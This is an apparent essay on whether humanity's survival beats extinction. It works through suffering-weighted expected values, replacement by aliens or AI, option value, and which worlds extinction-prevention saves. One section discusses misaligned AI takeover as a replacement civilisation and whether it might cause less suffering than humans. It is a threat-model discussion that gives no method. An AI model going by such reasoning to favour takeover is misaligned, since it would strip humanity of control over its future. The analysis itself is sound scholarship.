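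Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely around one star, with hardly any suffering. On the total view, this future might have only a tiny fraction of the value of a happy civilisation spread across billions of galaxies, even though it seems almost as good as a future could be. Even a vast and prosperous civilisation could lose most of its potential value by choosing the wrong theory of welfare. For example, it might fill space with blissful minds when friendship and understanding also matter, or support rich, active lives when only bliss matters.

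Their simplest model calculates a future's value by multiplying independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the expected product is (1/2)^5, or about 0.03. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth is also worth only 0.9^4 × 0.05, or about 0.03.

Modeling the future's value as a product of factors that can't be negative shows how the future can be far below the best, but not whether it is better than nothing. If one factor were average welfare and it fell slightly below zero, the product would become negative, and a larger population would make it worse. The need to get every factor right therefore lowers the expected value of survival, but whether that value becomes negative depends on how many of the failures involve suffering rather than missed opportunities.

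Moorhouse and MacAskill mostly expect missed opportunities. MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of the best feasible value. After studying how reflection and trade might help, he raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%. By this estimate survival is clearly good, but the *Better Futures* series mostly sets aside futures worse than extinction, so it gives limited evidence of how common they are. In a *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse also warns against imagining a future with one hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value as barren, because it could still be much better than today's world.

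A few moral views make it much more worrying if good futures are a narrow target. On one suffering-focused view, each extra happy life adds less value than the last, up to a limit, while each extra miserable life counts as much as the one before. Suppose the highest possible value is 1, a common-sense utopia around one star is worth 0.5, and a star system full of equally bad lives is worth −0.5. The good lives in a civilisation spread across 10^22 stars could be worth close to 1. But if just three of those stars had equally bad lives around them, the civilisation's value would be about 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. On such a view, almost any vast future is worse than extinction unless it contains practically no suffering.

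### What a mixture of futures is worth

Suppose that humanity survives and the future has a 10% chance of being very good (+100), an 89% chance of being slightly bad because of indifference (−1), and a 1% chance of being terrible (−100). The expected value is

0.10 × 100 − 0.89 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = 10 − 0.89 − 1 = +8.11.

In this example, survival has positive expected value even though the future has a 90% chance of being worse than nothing. Good futures add 10 to the total and bad futures subtract 1.89, which leaves 8.11. If bad futures count ten times as much, the total becomes 10 − 18.9 = −8.9. The total changes sign when bad futures are weighted by 10 / 1.89, or about 5.3.

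Small changes to these invented numbers can matter a great deal:

| Change to the example | Expected value | Weight on bad futures that makes it zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | +8.11 | 5.3 |
| Terrible futures have a 0.1% chance, and slightly bad ones 89.9% | +9.00 | 10.0 |
| Indifferent futures are worth +1 instead of −1 | +9.89 | 10.9 |
| Indifferent futures are worth −10 instead of −1 | +0.10 | 1.0 |
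| Very good futures are worth +10 instead of +100 | −0.89 | 0.5 |

The fourth row shows how much the optimistic argument depends on the side effects of indifference being mild. The last row shows how a narrow target could make survival bad. If even well-meaning agents achieve only a tenth of what we assumed, the good futures no longer make up for the rest.

Many people give suffering more weight than happiness, for reasons that don't depend on any forecast. In draft work that allows for uncertainty about which moral view is right, MacAskill tentatively estimates that bad things should count about four to ten times as much as good ones. The original example is worth +2.44 at a weight of four and −8.9 at a weight of ten. MacAskill expects agents to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones, so he still tends to favour work on making good futures better.

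The weight of 5.3 is also too generous to survival if the very good futures contain some suffering. Suppose that each consists of +110 in happiness and −10 in suffering. With equal weights this is still +100, and the expected value is still +8.11. But if suffering counts k times as much everywhere, the expected value is

0.10 × (110 − 10k) − 1.89k = 11 − 2.89k,

which becomes negative once k is above about 3.8. On a threshold view, a 1% chance of agony is enough to make survival worse, unless extinction would lead to as much agony or more.

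## What would exist if humans died out

The last section treated a universe without humanity as worth zero, but such a universe would probably still contain life and not stay empty for long. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect some life on Earth to survive human extinction unless the cause is a cosmic catastrophe, certain kinds of nanotechnology, or a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with ours). E therefore has to include both the wild animals that would remain and whatever a replacement civilisation might do with the resources humanity would otherwise have used. That civilisation could be an AI, a later Earth species or extraterrestrials.

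### How likely is a replacement?

If a pandemic killed every person but spared most other mammals, other species would have hundreds of millions of years to evolve high intelligence and build a technological civilisation. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill puts the chance of this above 50%. Even if no other species did so, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. With exactly 50% for each, the chance that another civilisation would replace ours is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%.

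Suppose humanity's future is worth 100 and a replacement's future would be worth the same. E, the expected value of what would exist if humans died out, is then 75, so the value of survival is 25 instead of 100. MacAskill likewise suggests that replacements could make preventing extinction about 75% less valuable.

These probabilities are guesses. Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the chance that a nonhuman civilisation would settle space at 30%. Some models of how civilisations spread imply a much higher figure, while the "rare Earth" hypothesis, that very few planets can produce complex life, implies a lower one.

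### When a bad human future is the lesser evil

Replacements matter most to people who expect human settlement of space to be bad, because extinction might only make room for something worse. Suppose human settlement has a value of −h, where h is positive. If humanity dies out, a replacement settles space with probability p, and its settlement is x times as bad as ours. Otherwise space stays empty, with a value of zero. Then S is −h, E is −pxh, and

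S − E = −h + pxh = h × (px − 1).

Survival is therefore better only if x is greater than 1/p, a condition that comes from a critique of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's essay.

If human settlement of space has a value of −10 and the chance of a replacement settling space after extinction (p) is 50%, survival is better than extinction only if the replacement is more than twice as bad as humanity (x > 2). This is because extinction also brings a 50% chance that nobody settles space. If x is 3, extinction has an expected value of 0.5 × −30 = −15, so survival is better by 5. If x is 1.5, extinction has an expected value of −7.5, so extinction is better by 2.5. The replacement has to be more than 3.3 times as bad if p is 30%, and more than 1.3 times as bad if p is 75%.

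The same reasoning applies in reverse to people who expect human settlement to be good. If settlement is worth +10 and p is 0.5, survival is better unless a replacement would be at least twice as good as humanity.

### Why pessimists and optimists react differently

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that the possibility of a replacement should make pessimists about human settlement favour survival more, but can make optimists favour it either more or less. They assume that a nonhuman civilisation would produce less good for each unit of bad than humanity would. In the invented example below, every civilisation produces 210 units of good and bad combined, a replacement's ratio of good to bad is half humanity's, and p is 0.5.

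| Forecast | Humanity settles space | A replacement settles space | Value of survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pessimistic | 70 − 140 = −70 | 42 − 168 = −126 | −7 |
| Slightly optimistic | 126 − 84 = +42 | 90 − 120 = −30 | +57 |
| Very optimistic | 168 − 42 = +126 | 140 − 70 = +70 | +91 |

If space would otherwise stay empty, the value of survival equals the value of human settlement. The chance that another civilisation would replace humans raises the value of survival from −70 to −7 for the pessimist and from 42 to 57 for the slight optimist, but lowers it from 126 to 91 for the strong optimist. This chance counts in favour of survival whenever the replacement would be worse than empty space. A pessimist who assumes that the replacement would have a worse ratio than human civilisation must expect it to be worse than empty space, because the pessimist already thinks human settlement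 is.

Someone who thinks the first and third forecasts are equally likely would raise their estimate of the value of survival from 28 to 42. Brauner and Grosse-Holz draw the same conclusion for people who find pessimism and optimism about equally plausible.

The pessimist's estimate rises so much partly because the replacement produces as much good and bad combined as humanity. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz recognise that a civilisation with values unrelated to ours might produce little that we care about, good or bad. If its combined total were 42 instead of 210, its settlement would be worth −25.2 to the pessimist, the value of survival would be −57.4, and x in the earlier condition would fall from 1.8 to 0.36. A civilisation can therefore do less harm than humanity even if its balance of good and bad is worse.

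### Would replacements be worse than humanity?

The main reason to expect replacements to do worse than our descendants is that the preferences we would have after careful reflection probably depend partly on human culture and the structure of the human brain. If so, our descendants are more likely to share those preferences than aliens are. But several people who read a draft of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's essay expected their own not to depend on anything specifically human.

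The aliens who settle the most space may also be less compassionate than aliens in general. A civilisation that wants to spread life whatever its quality will probably expand further than one that creates new beings only if they will live well. Even if most civilisations are compassionate, the ones that reach our part of the universe might not be.

Human concern for others seems to have grown partly out of the advantages of cooperation, and any species that crosses space has probably had to cooperate too, which is a reason to expect it to behave like humans. Maxime Riché's *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* starts from the "mediocrity principle", which treats humanity as a typical civilisation unless evidence suggests otherwise.

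Humanity's moral record is mixed. People have extended moral concern from their own tribes to strangers and, to some extent, to animals. They have also committed genocide and built factory farms, and they are more prone to planned aggression than most primates. Another species might coordinate better than humans do. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention intelligent ants, which might be less likely than people to create an AI they could not control.

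Some replacements might cause less suffering because they cared less about others. In the earlier example, Alice could threaten Bob only because he cared about animals. Enemies could not threaten a civilisation this way if it cared about nobody, but such a civilisation would also have no reason to help anyone.

These arguments are too weak to show that x is above 2, let alone 3.3. They don't show that x is about 1 either, since a small chance of a terrible replacement could greatly raise its expected value. If x has a 90% chance of being 1 and a 10% chance of being 20, its expected value is 2.9, which is enough to favour survival if p is 0.5. But humanity might also turn out terribly, and a higher chance of that would raise h and so lower x.

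### How much would others take?

Replacements would also arrive late. A later Earth species would probably need millions of years to match our technology, and aliens might take billions to get here. Meanwhile, stars would burn through their fuel and the expansion of the universe would carry distant galaxies out of reach, leaving fewer resources for a replacement. If a replacement did twice as much harm as humanity with each unit of resources but could reach only 60% as many, it would do 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 times as much harm overall, so x would be 1.2.

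Riché estimates in *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* that if humanity never settled space, other civilisations would eventually take 84% of the resources humanity would have used. Lukas Finnveden's earlier, more conservative estimate is 64%. In his analysis, humanity would get only about 5% of the region it could reach, because others would take the rest. Without humanity, 36% of that 5% would go unused, so human settlement would increase the share of the region that anyone uses by only about 1.8 percentage points.

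Both of Riché's percentages depend on evidential decision theory, a disputed theory of rational choice. On this theory, as in Knutsson's argument for cooperation, our choices are evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will do, so the results of decisions by any exact copies of us also count. A universe with many civilisations is likely to contain more of these copies, so it gets more weight. Causal decision theory counts only what our own act causes.

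To see how much this can matter, suppose the universe is equally likely to be empty or crowded. In the empty one, there is a single copy of us, whose descendants could use 100 units of resources that nobody else would take. In the crowded one, there are 100 copies, each of whose descendants could use 10 units, and others would take 90% of those if they didn't. If we weight the two universes by what our own descendants would use, the share that others would recover is

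(0 × 100 + 0.9 × 10) / 110 = about 8%.

If we count all the copies' descendants, it is

(0 × 100 + 0.9 × 1,000) / 1,100 = about 82%.

Riché similarly finds that, on causal decision theory, the claim that others would take most of our resources is mostly false. He suggests that someone unsure which theory is right may still follow evidential decision theory, because many more decisions are at stake on that theory. This reasoning gives more influence to a theory with larger stakes, and people who doubt that copies' decisions are relevant have reason to resist it.

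The estimates leave out the chance of a later species arising on Earth, which would raise them even on causal decision theory, and the decay of resources before others arrive, which would lower them.

If the 84% figure is right and others would use the resources just as well as we would, an effort to prevent extinction that would otherwise be worth a million lives would still be worth 160,000. In an online exchange, Riché agrees that aliens reduce the value of preventing extinction by a factor of ten at most. The reduction would be larger only if we learned that intelligent life would quickly reappear on Earth, or that it is much more common elsewhere than his best guess implies.

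A reduction of this size makes little difference to the astronomical figures on the total view, but it matters more to the choice between preventing extinction and improving the human future. Others would make up for most of what extinction lost, but not for a human future that went worse than it could have. Improving that future would therefore become about six times as important relative to preventing extinction. The value of survival would also depend more on how well others behave. If they used the resources more than about 1.19 times (1/0.84) as well as humanity, extinction would be better in the long run.

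### When the replacement is an AI

Extinction caused by misaligned AI is a special case because the AI would itself be a replacement. It could start settling space without waiting millions of years for another species to evolve, so p could be close to 1. Preventing this kind of extinction mainly changes who settles space, rather than whether anyone does. If p is close to 1, survival is better on the view that human settlement would be bad, even if x is only slightly above 1.

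MacAskill argues in the Forethought essay that believing civilisation is better than empty space gives no long-term reason to prevent an AI takeover. The reason has to be that the AI's civilisation would be worse than ours, and someone who thinks nobody can predict which civilisations will be better has no basis for thinking it would be.

According to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, space settlement guided by human values would be better on nearly all moral views than settlement by an AI with arbitrary values. An AI might create vast numbers of digital minds as tools, regardless of whether they suffered, and it would have no reason to create the things we value. If human settlement is worth +100 and the AI's is worth −5, preventing an AI takeover is worth 105 in the long run, compared with 100 if space would otherwise stay empty.

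The comparison is less clear for people who prioritize preventing suffering. An AI indifferent to life would not aim to spread it or to cause suffering for its own sake. The critique that gives the x and p condition tentatively suggests that a misaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than people. If human settlement is worth −10 and the AI's is worth −9, extinction is better by 1, leaving aside the deaths of everyone now alive. But forecasts of either future are far too uncertain to establish such a small difference.

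If aliens would use our resources well, an AI takeover is much worse than other kinds of extinction. Suppose that humans would produce 100 units of value from our share of resources, and that aliens would recover 84% of those resources and use them equally well. A pandemic that killed everyone would then reduce the total by 16 units. An AI that used everything for something worthless would reduce it by all 100, because it would also keep the aliens out. Riché therefore rejects the suggestion that letting a misaligned AI loose would be much like leaving space to other civilisations, and considers letting one loose strongly negative.

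An AI could also take over without killing everyone. According to *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, people would still lose power, and the future would probably be much less good. Whether the AI takes control therefore matters more for the long run than how many people it kills. An AI might instead kill everyone before it could run power stations and factories by itself. If it then broke down, space would be left to a later Earth species or to aliens, as it would be after a pandemic that killed everyone.

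### Relieving suffering that already exists

The universe may already contain a great deal of suffering. If nobody could ever affect it, it would be part of both S and E and would cancel out. But if our descendants could relieve some of it, that would count in favour of survival, even for people who see no value in creating happy lives.

Animals may be suffering on other planets. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also mention stranger possibilities, such as that fundamental physics involves some kind of experience, or that we live in a simulation and could affect what lies outside it. They expect most of the benefit to come from things nobody has thought of yet, because people have repeatedly discovered that they care about more than they had realised.

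They illustrate the argument with four guesses:

- There is a 20% chance that we would conclude, after learning and reflecting more, that the universe is already full of beings or things that matter morally.
- In that case, agents who share our values would spend 25% of their altruistic resources on relieving existing suffering or other bad things.
- The ratio of spending on parallel preferences to spending on opposed ones is again 40 to 1.
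- A unit of resources can relieve as much suffering as it can create.

For every unit of resources that agents spend on creating suffering, they would then spend an expected 40 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 2 units on relieving it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz regard this as an upper bound, because the universe might not contain enough suffering to use up all the resources available for relieving it.

The critique keeps the other guesses but puts the ratio of helpful to harmful effort at 10 to 1 at most, below the 20 to 1 needed to break even. At 10 to 1, agents would spend only 10 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.5 units on relief for each unit spent on creating suffering, so they would cause twice as much suffering as they relieved.

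The critique argues for a lower ratio because civilisations that spread widely will probably favour spreading life, and may count this as helping. Descendants who found a planet of suffering animals might try to make the animals more numerous. Tomasik has a similar worry about experience in fundamental physics. Even if future people came to care about it, he expects they would be more likely to make it more vivid, which he would oppose, than to reduce it.

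More seriously, the estimate counts only suffering that agents create on purpose. In the last section's example, agents spent 2% of their resources on preferences parallel to ours and 0.05% on opposed ones, also a ratio of 40 to 1. Each unit spent on creating happiness or suffering produced 1,000 units of it. If relieving suffering were equally efficient, agents would relieve an average of 0.02 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 1 unit of suffering per unit of resources and deliberately create 0.5. The net relief of 0.5 would disappear if the other 98% of resources caused an average of slightly more than half a unit of suffering per unit spent. The earlier example put that average harm at 10.

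For someone who gives preventing suffering absolute priority, this argument makes survival good only if indifferent agents cause very little new suffering, or if relieving suffering takes far fewer resources than creating it. An advanced civilisation could perhaps relieve suffering with few resources. Settlers who mined whole planets for materials might end the suffering of wild animals there without intending to, just as cities and farms have replaced wild habitats on Earth. But an AI or alien civilisation that mined the same planets would have the same effect, so this favours human survival only if nobody else would have reached those planets.

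## Whether survival lets wiser successors decide

Forecasts about animals, future agents and replacement civilisations are so uncertain that many people can't tell whether survival would be better than extinction. One response is to leave the question to people who will know more. If our descendants conclude that settling space would do more harm than good, they can stay on Earth, whereas no human would be left to correct extinction if it turned out to be a mistake. So people who are unsure about the value of the future seem to have a reason to keep humanity going for now.

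Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, finds this argument in both Bostrom's and MacAskill's work. MacAskill wrote in 2014 that if humanity survives, it can always let itself go extinct later or, more realistically, reduce its numbers. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider only the choice not to settle space. That choice is less drastic, since nobody has to die or remain childless, but it could still prevent most of the possible harm because nearly all expected future beings would live in space.

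The benefit of leaving a choice open is called option value. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Ord and the philosopher Krister Bykvist explain how to calculate the value of learning something before choosing. Jonny can rent a beach stall for $10 and sell $50 worth of ice cream if the day is sunny, but nothing if it rains. If sun and rain are equally likely, renting the stall is worth 0.5 × $40 − 0.5 × $10 = $15. If he could find out the weather first, he would rent only on a sunny day, which is worth 0.5 × $40 = $20. Knowing the weather in advance is therefore worth $5 to him, but it would be worth nothing if he were going to rent the stall either way.

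Likewise, if our successors would settle space regardless of what they learned, even much greater wisdom would create no option value.

### What successors would need

An option is most valuable when we don't know whether we will need it, we can't get it back once it is gone, and someone will be able to use it with better information. Rozendal thinks human survival meets the first two conditions fairly well. Another intelligent species might evolve after us, but nobody could choose to bring humanity back. It is less clear that survival meets the third condition, because our successors might not be able to choose well.

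Leaving the decision to our successors would be an improvement only if they had better values than ours, or at least better knowledge. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that many of our ancestors' moral views disgust us, and that each generation tends to regard its own views as obviously correct. Ours will probably change too. Successors may also be better at predicting what life in space would be like, which could make up for some differences in values. Suppose we care only about reducing pain, while they care equally about reducing pain, making art and doing science. Leaving the decision to them could still result in less pain than deciding ourselves, because they would understand the consequences much better.

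Successors would also have to act on what they learned, perhaps against strong economic incentives to expand. And they would have to stop everyone else from expanding, since one group of settlers could be enough to fill a galaxy. A little progress in each of these respects is not enough, because a society that is wiser than ours but still can't stop the first settlers from leaving creates no option value.

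The option also expires once space settlement begins. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* quotes a warning from the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide to s-risks that the distances between settlements could make it very hard for them to coordinate on any moral priority. To keep the option open, every generation has to decide again to stay. If the chance that somebody leaves anyway is 1% each century, the chance that nobody leaves is about 37% over a hundred centuries (0.99^100) and about 0.004% over a thousand.

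In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (2018), Lukas Gloor notes that delaying space settlement matters very little compared with how well it goes, unless the delay lasts something like millions of years. Successors could therefore spend ten thousand years studying the question and still settle almost as much of the universe.

Even so, deferring to successors makes sense only if we have good reason to trust them. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, an essay from 2026, defends deference in general by comparing it to taking a doctor's advice. A patient can learn which treatment is better without seeing the doctor's evidence, if the patient has independent grounds for thinking the doctor is well informed. The essay adds that the period of waiting must not remove any of the options or have effects large enough to outweigh everything else in the comparison.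 Human survival could violate both conditions. Before any wise successors exist, a dictatorship might make itself permanent, or people might cause a great deal of suffering. Some efforts to prevent extinction do more than others to ensure that mistakes can be corrected later.

### Four possible futures

Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate the limits of option value with a person who thinks there is a 50% chance that, after ideal reflection, they would hold a suffering-focused view, and a 50% chance that they would hold a "balanced" view, which also values creating good things. This person also thinks the future is equally likely to belong to indifferent agents, whose preferences are unrelated to the person's own, or to good agents, who have exactly the preferences the person would reach after reflection.

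The table gives invented values for settling space, where leaving it empty is worth zero.

| View the person would reach | Indifferent agents settle space | Good agents settle space |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suffering-focused | −100 | −10 |
| Balanced | −5 | 100 |

Each combination has a probability of 25%. If every agent settles space regardless, the expected value is

0.25 × (−100 − 10 − 5 + 100) = −3.75.

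But good agents who held the suffering-focused view would choose not to settle, so the −10 becomes zero:

0.25 × (−100 + 0 − 5 + 100) = −1.25.

The option is therefore worth 2.5. Survival is still worse than an empty universe, because indifferent agents never use the option and the −100 remains in the calculation. If indifferent agents also refrained from settling whenever it would be bad, the expected value would be 0.25 × 100 = 25. Good agents' restraint adds only 2.5 of the 28.75 units that universal restraint would add, or about 9%.

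In this example, a permanent and peaceful ban on settling space would be worth zero, while leaving the choice to successors would be worth −1.25. Deferring to successors therefore isn't automatically the cautious choice, although nobody today could enforce such a ban.

The numbers are only illustrative, so the negative total is no evidence that survival is bad. If the two moral views remain equally likely, survival is good when the chance of good agents is above about 54% without the option, or about 51% with it. So the option changes the verdict only for someone whose estimate falls between those two figures.

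Brauner and Grosse-Holz also modelled a future whose value has a 90% confidence interval from −0.9 to 0.9, in arbitrary units, and found an option value of 0.07. This would make survival slightly good for someone who otherwise thought the good and bad possibilities exactly cancelled out. If the possible values follow a bell curve centred on zero, being able to avoid every bad future would be worth about 0.22. Successors would then secure about a third of the possible benefit, a much larger share than in the four-way example. The 0.07 estimate, and therefore the one-third share, depends on guesses about how often successors would be willing and able to refrain.

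### Could successors prevent the worst futures?

In a part of the thesis also shared separately as *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, Rozendal divides possible successors by whether they could change humanity's course and whether they would want to if the future looked bad. Only successors who are both able and motivated create option value. But a humanity that is powerful, well coordinated and concerned for everyone's good would probably have a good future anyway. The bad futures people worry about mostly involve very powerful successors who lack wisdom or coordination.

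Gloor makes the same objection to people who would focus on preventing extinction and leave moral philosophy to later generations. If suffering-focused ethics is right, successors would act on it "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed", when thoughtful altruists were already in charge. Gloor expects most future suffering to come from events that unexpectedly become irreversible. People today may be better able to prevent some of these than anyone will be later.

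*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* asks why a world would be terrible at all if its inhabitants could reflect carefully and agree to stop. One answer is that the terrible part may not have happened yet. A society with decent institutions and good intentions might, for example, plan to fill other planets with wildlife because it wrongly believes that insects can't suffer. If it discovered the error before the first launch, it could cancel the plan.

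This is the best reply to the objection, because the argument doesn't require successors to be able to rescue every bad future. It needs only some of the pessimistic cases to be correctable. The division into good and indifferent agents is also too sharp, since real agents might care a little, or might share power with others who care a lot. In the four-way example, if 5% of the −100 cases could be corrected, the total would rise to zero:

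0.25 × (−95 + 0 − 5 + 100) = 0.

Survival would be good if successors corrected more than 5% of the worst cases. But if those cases were worth −200 instead of −100, successors would have to correct more than half of them. Option value could therefore be decisive when the good and bad futures are nearly balanced. Someone who thinks the futures that successors couldn't correct are extremely bad would have much less reason to be persuaded by it.

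Gloor also accepts that option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important, though not overwhelmingly so, and gives three reasons:

- Even after long reflection, successors would still face some risk of causing vast suffering, and they could reduce it.
- They might make discoveries that changed their priorities, for example by showing that failing to relieve existing suffering is a greater danger than creating more.
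- If many people concluded after reflection that creating happiness matters a great deal, the future would probably contain more of it than we would now expect.

Successors could also make the opposite mistake and refuse to settle space when settling would be good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think their kind of option value is very unlikely to be negative, because altruistic successors would hardly refuse in exactly the wrong cases. But successors could do more harm than good even if they were usually right. In the four-way example, refusing saves 10 if the suffering-focused view is right and loses 100 if the balanced view is right. The example assumes that good agents have the correct preferences, so they never make this mistake. If they wrongly refused in one in ten of the cases where the balanced view was right, the expected loss would be 0.25 × 0.1 × 100 = 2.5, cancelling the option's entire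 benefit.

Rozendal raises a more extreme version of this problem. If a small group of altruists could end humanity because the future looked terrible, a small group with other motives could do the same even if the future looked wonderful.

### Who gains most from leaving the choice open

Option value is greatest for people who expect reflection to change their moral views a lot and who trust successors to reflect well. It also depends on what they are unsure about. Suppose two people are equally torn between the suffering-focused and balanced views, and both accept the invented values in the table.

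| Chance of good agents | Value of survival without the option | Value with the option | Option value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 35.25 | 39.75 | 4.5 |
| 10% | −42.75 | −42.25 | 0.5 |

The optimist is mainly unsure about ethics, which good successors could help with, but the pessimist mainly doubts that successors will be good, and leaving the decision to them doesn't remove that doubt. The option of leaving it to them is worth nine times as much to the optimist as to the pessimist, and the optimist already had a strong reason to want humanity to survive.

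People with very stable moral views gain less from wiser successors, who have no moral insight to offer them. If someone is certain that no happiness can make up for agony, and no amount of reflection would change their mind, they can benefit only from successors' better knowledge of the facts. Successors might learn, for instance, that digital workers can't suffer, or that the universe is already full of suffering that people could relieve.

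Rozendal also doubts that philosophers will soon agree on population ethics, where impossibility theorems show that no theory can satisfy every principle that seems compelling. Successors would have far more time than we do, and might change their minds about which principles to give up, but they would still have to give up at least one.

Option value is even lower for people with unusual values, and deferring can even be harmful by their standards, because thoughtful successors will sometimes do the opposite of what such people want. One commenter on *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* fears that even a thoughtful humanity might approve of harsh retribution, or accept enormous risks of suffering for enormous benefits. The commenter compares this to a paperclip-making AI that pauses to reflect on whether its paperclips should be green or blue.

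Gloor rejects the claim that people who lean strongly towards suffering-focused ethics should make preventing extinction a top priority if they have even a small credence, perhaps 1% to 20%, in more optimistic moral views. Suppose someone gives the balanced view a credence of only 10% and uses the values from the four-way example. If good agents were certain to control the future, survival would be worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, because they would settle space only if the balanced view were right. If there is a 50% chance that indifferent agents will control it instead, survival is worth about −40, even with the option of leaving the decision to successors.

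## How the way extinction is averted changes the futures that follow

A nuclear treaty and a worldwide secret police might each make extinction one percentage point less likely, but few people would expect both to lead to the same future. The formula d × (S − E) gives both the same value because it leaves out their side effects, which can also determine whether later generations will be free to correct mistakes.

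### Selection and alteration

A marginal surviving world is a future in which humanity survives only because of an effort to prevent extinction. The selection effect is the possibility that such worlds, which were heading for disaster, are worse than the average world in which humanity survives.

Most efforts to prevent extinction also have an alteration effect, meaning that they change futures in which humanity would have survived anyway. For example, a treaty can make governments more cooperative even if there was never going to be a war.

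Let M be the average value of the marginal surviving worlds, and ΔS the average change in the worlds that would have survived anyway. If extinction has a value of zero and a probability of p, the effort is worth approximately

d × M + (1 − p) × ΔS.

Suppose the chance of survival is 80% and surviving worlds are worth 100 on average, as are those that would survive only because of an effort to reduce extinction risk. If the effort raises the chance of survival by one percentage point, it adds 0.01 × 100 = 1. If it also makes the other surviving worlds 1.25% worse, it subtracts 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, which cancels the gain. If the worlds that survive only because of the effort are worth just 20 on average, making the others 0.25% worse is enough to cancel the gain.

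| Chance of survival | Fall in quality that cancels a one-point gain, if M is 100 | The same, if M is 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 1.05% | 0.21% |
| 80% | 1.25% | 0.25% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 10% | 2% |

The alteration effect therefore matters most to people who think extinction is unlikely. Estimates of the risk vary widely. In the written debate *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett 2025), Greg Colbourn puts the chance that misaligned AI wipes out the biosphere this century at about 90%, unless governments enforce a global moratorium. MacAskill puts the chance of an event this century that permanently ends intelligent life from Earth at 1% to 5%, but he counts a civilisation of AIs as survival.

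Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) uses a similar formula, with an 80% chance of survival and an average surviving future worth 10% of the best feasible one. Raising that 10% by one point is worth eight times as much as raising the chance of survival by one point. Forethought also guesses that work on quality is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival. But an effort to prevent extinction can change the quality of the future unintentionally, possibly for the worse.

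Changing the futures that follow can also make an effort to prevent extinction good on a pessimistic view. If M is −20, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point lowers expected value by 0.2. The effort is still good overall if it also improves the worlds that would have survived anyway by more than 0.25 units, because 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2.

### Which worlds need saving

*Which World Gets Saved* (Trammell 2018) compares asteroids with war to illustrate how the type of catastrophe averted affects which kind of world is saved. An asteroid is as likely to hit a peaceful world as a violent one, so deflecting it saves an average world. A world war is more likely to destroy a violent world than a peaceful one, so preventing it tends to save a world that is more violent than average.

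Suppose there is a 60% chance that people can learn to live in peace, which would make the future worth +100. There is a 40% chance that wars and mass torture will always recur, which would make it worth −100. Deflecting an asteroid then saves a world worth 60 − 40 = +20 on average. If war has a 1% chance of causing extinction in the peaceful case and a 20% chance in the violent case, the average world saved by preventing war is worth

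(0.6 × 0.01 × 100 − 0.4 × 0.20 × 100) / (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.20) = about −86.

On these invented numbers, preventing asteroid impacts is good and preventing war is bad, unless it also has large benefits in worlds that would have survived anyway. Trammell compares the risk of war in this case to a fuse that cuts the power before the house burns down.

Readers of the essay replied that a nuclear war could start by accident, and that such a war would be little evidence that people are violent. Trammell accepted that preventing nuclear war might therefore not differ much from deflecting asteroids. Another reader argued that behaviour may depend heavily on circumstances. If so, one leader's decision to start a war is little evidence of how people will behave thousands of years later.

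Forethought shows that selection can matter a great deal even if no future is worse than extinction. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and a surviving future is worth 19% of the best feasible one. If it is badly run, the risk is 38% and a surviving future is worth 1%. Learning that a catastrophe would have happened without the effort makes it 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.02) = 95% likely that the world is badly run. M is then

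0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%.

Forethought compares this with 10%, the average of 1% and 19%, and concludes that raising the chance of survival is about a fifth as valuable as it first appears. The gap is slightly larger if we compare M with the average surviving world. Well-run worlds survive more often, so that average is (0.98 × 19% + 0.62 × 1%) / 1.6, or about 12%.

This reasoning treats the danger as evidence about what the world is like, which is legitimate because the effort doesn't change how well run the world already was. But it also assumes that the effort prevents the same share of catastrophes in both kinds of world. If safety research instead prevents 10% of catastrophes in the well-run world, where developers use it, and only 1% in the badly run world, where most ignore it, M rises to about 7.2%. Trammell makes a similar point about efforts to widen people's moral concern.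 These efforts make war less likely only if people actually become kinder, so the worlds they save are disproportionately good.

Forethought also gives an argument that worlds saved from AI takeover could be unusually good. Nobody knows how much capability a given amount of computation can produce. If it can produce a great deal, AI will become dangerous sooner, but a surviving civilisation will also be able to create more value with the same computers. Forethought thinks this argument is weaker than the argument that dangerous worlds are badly run, but considers that debatable.

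A saved world may also remain in danger. If a defence against one engineered virus saves humanity, somebody was willing and able to release that virus, and others might try to cause similar harm with a different technology. One of Trammell's readers suggested that broader defences, which work against anyone who wants to cause mass harm, could therefore be better than defences against current biological techniques.

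### Catastrophes that people survive

Efforts to prevent extinction usually prevent smaller disasters too, and the benefits can last far beyond the lives of people today. Brauner and Grosse-Holz define a global catastrophe as one that kills hundreds of millions of people and makes society collapse. They roughly estimate that preventing global catastrophes has about half as much long-term impact as preventing extinction. This would be true, for example, if an effort prevented ten such catastrophes for every extinction it prevented, and each catastrophe would have reduced the future's value by 5%.

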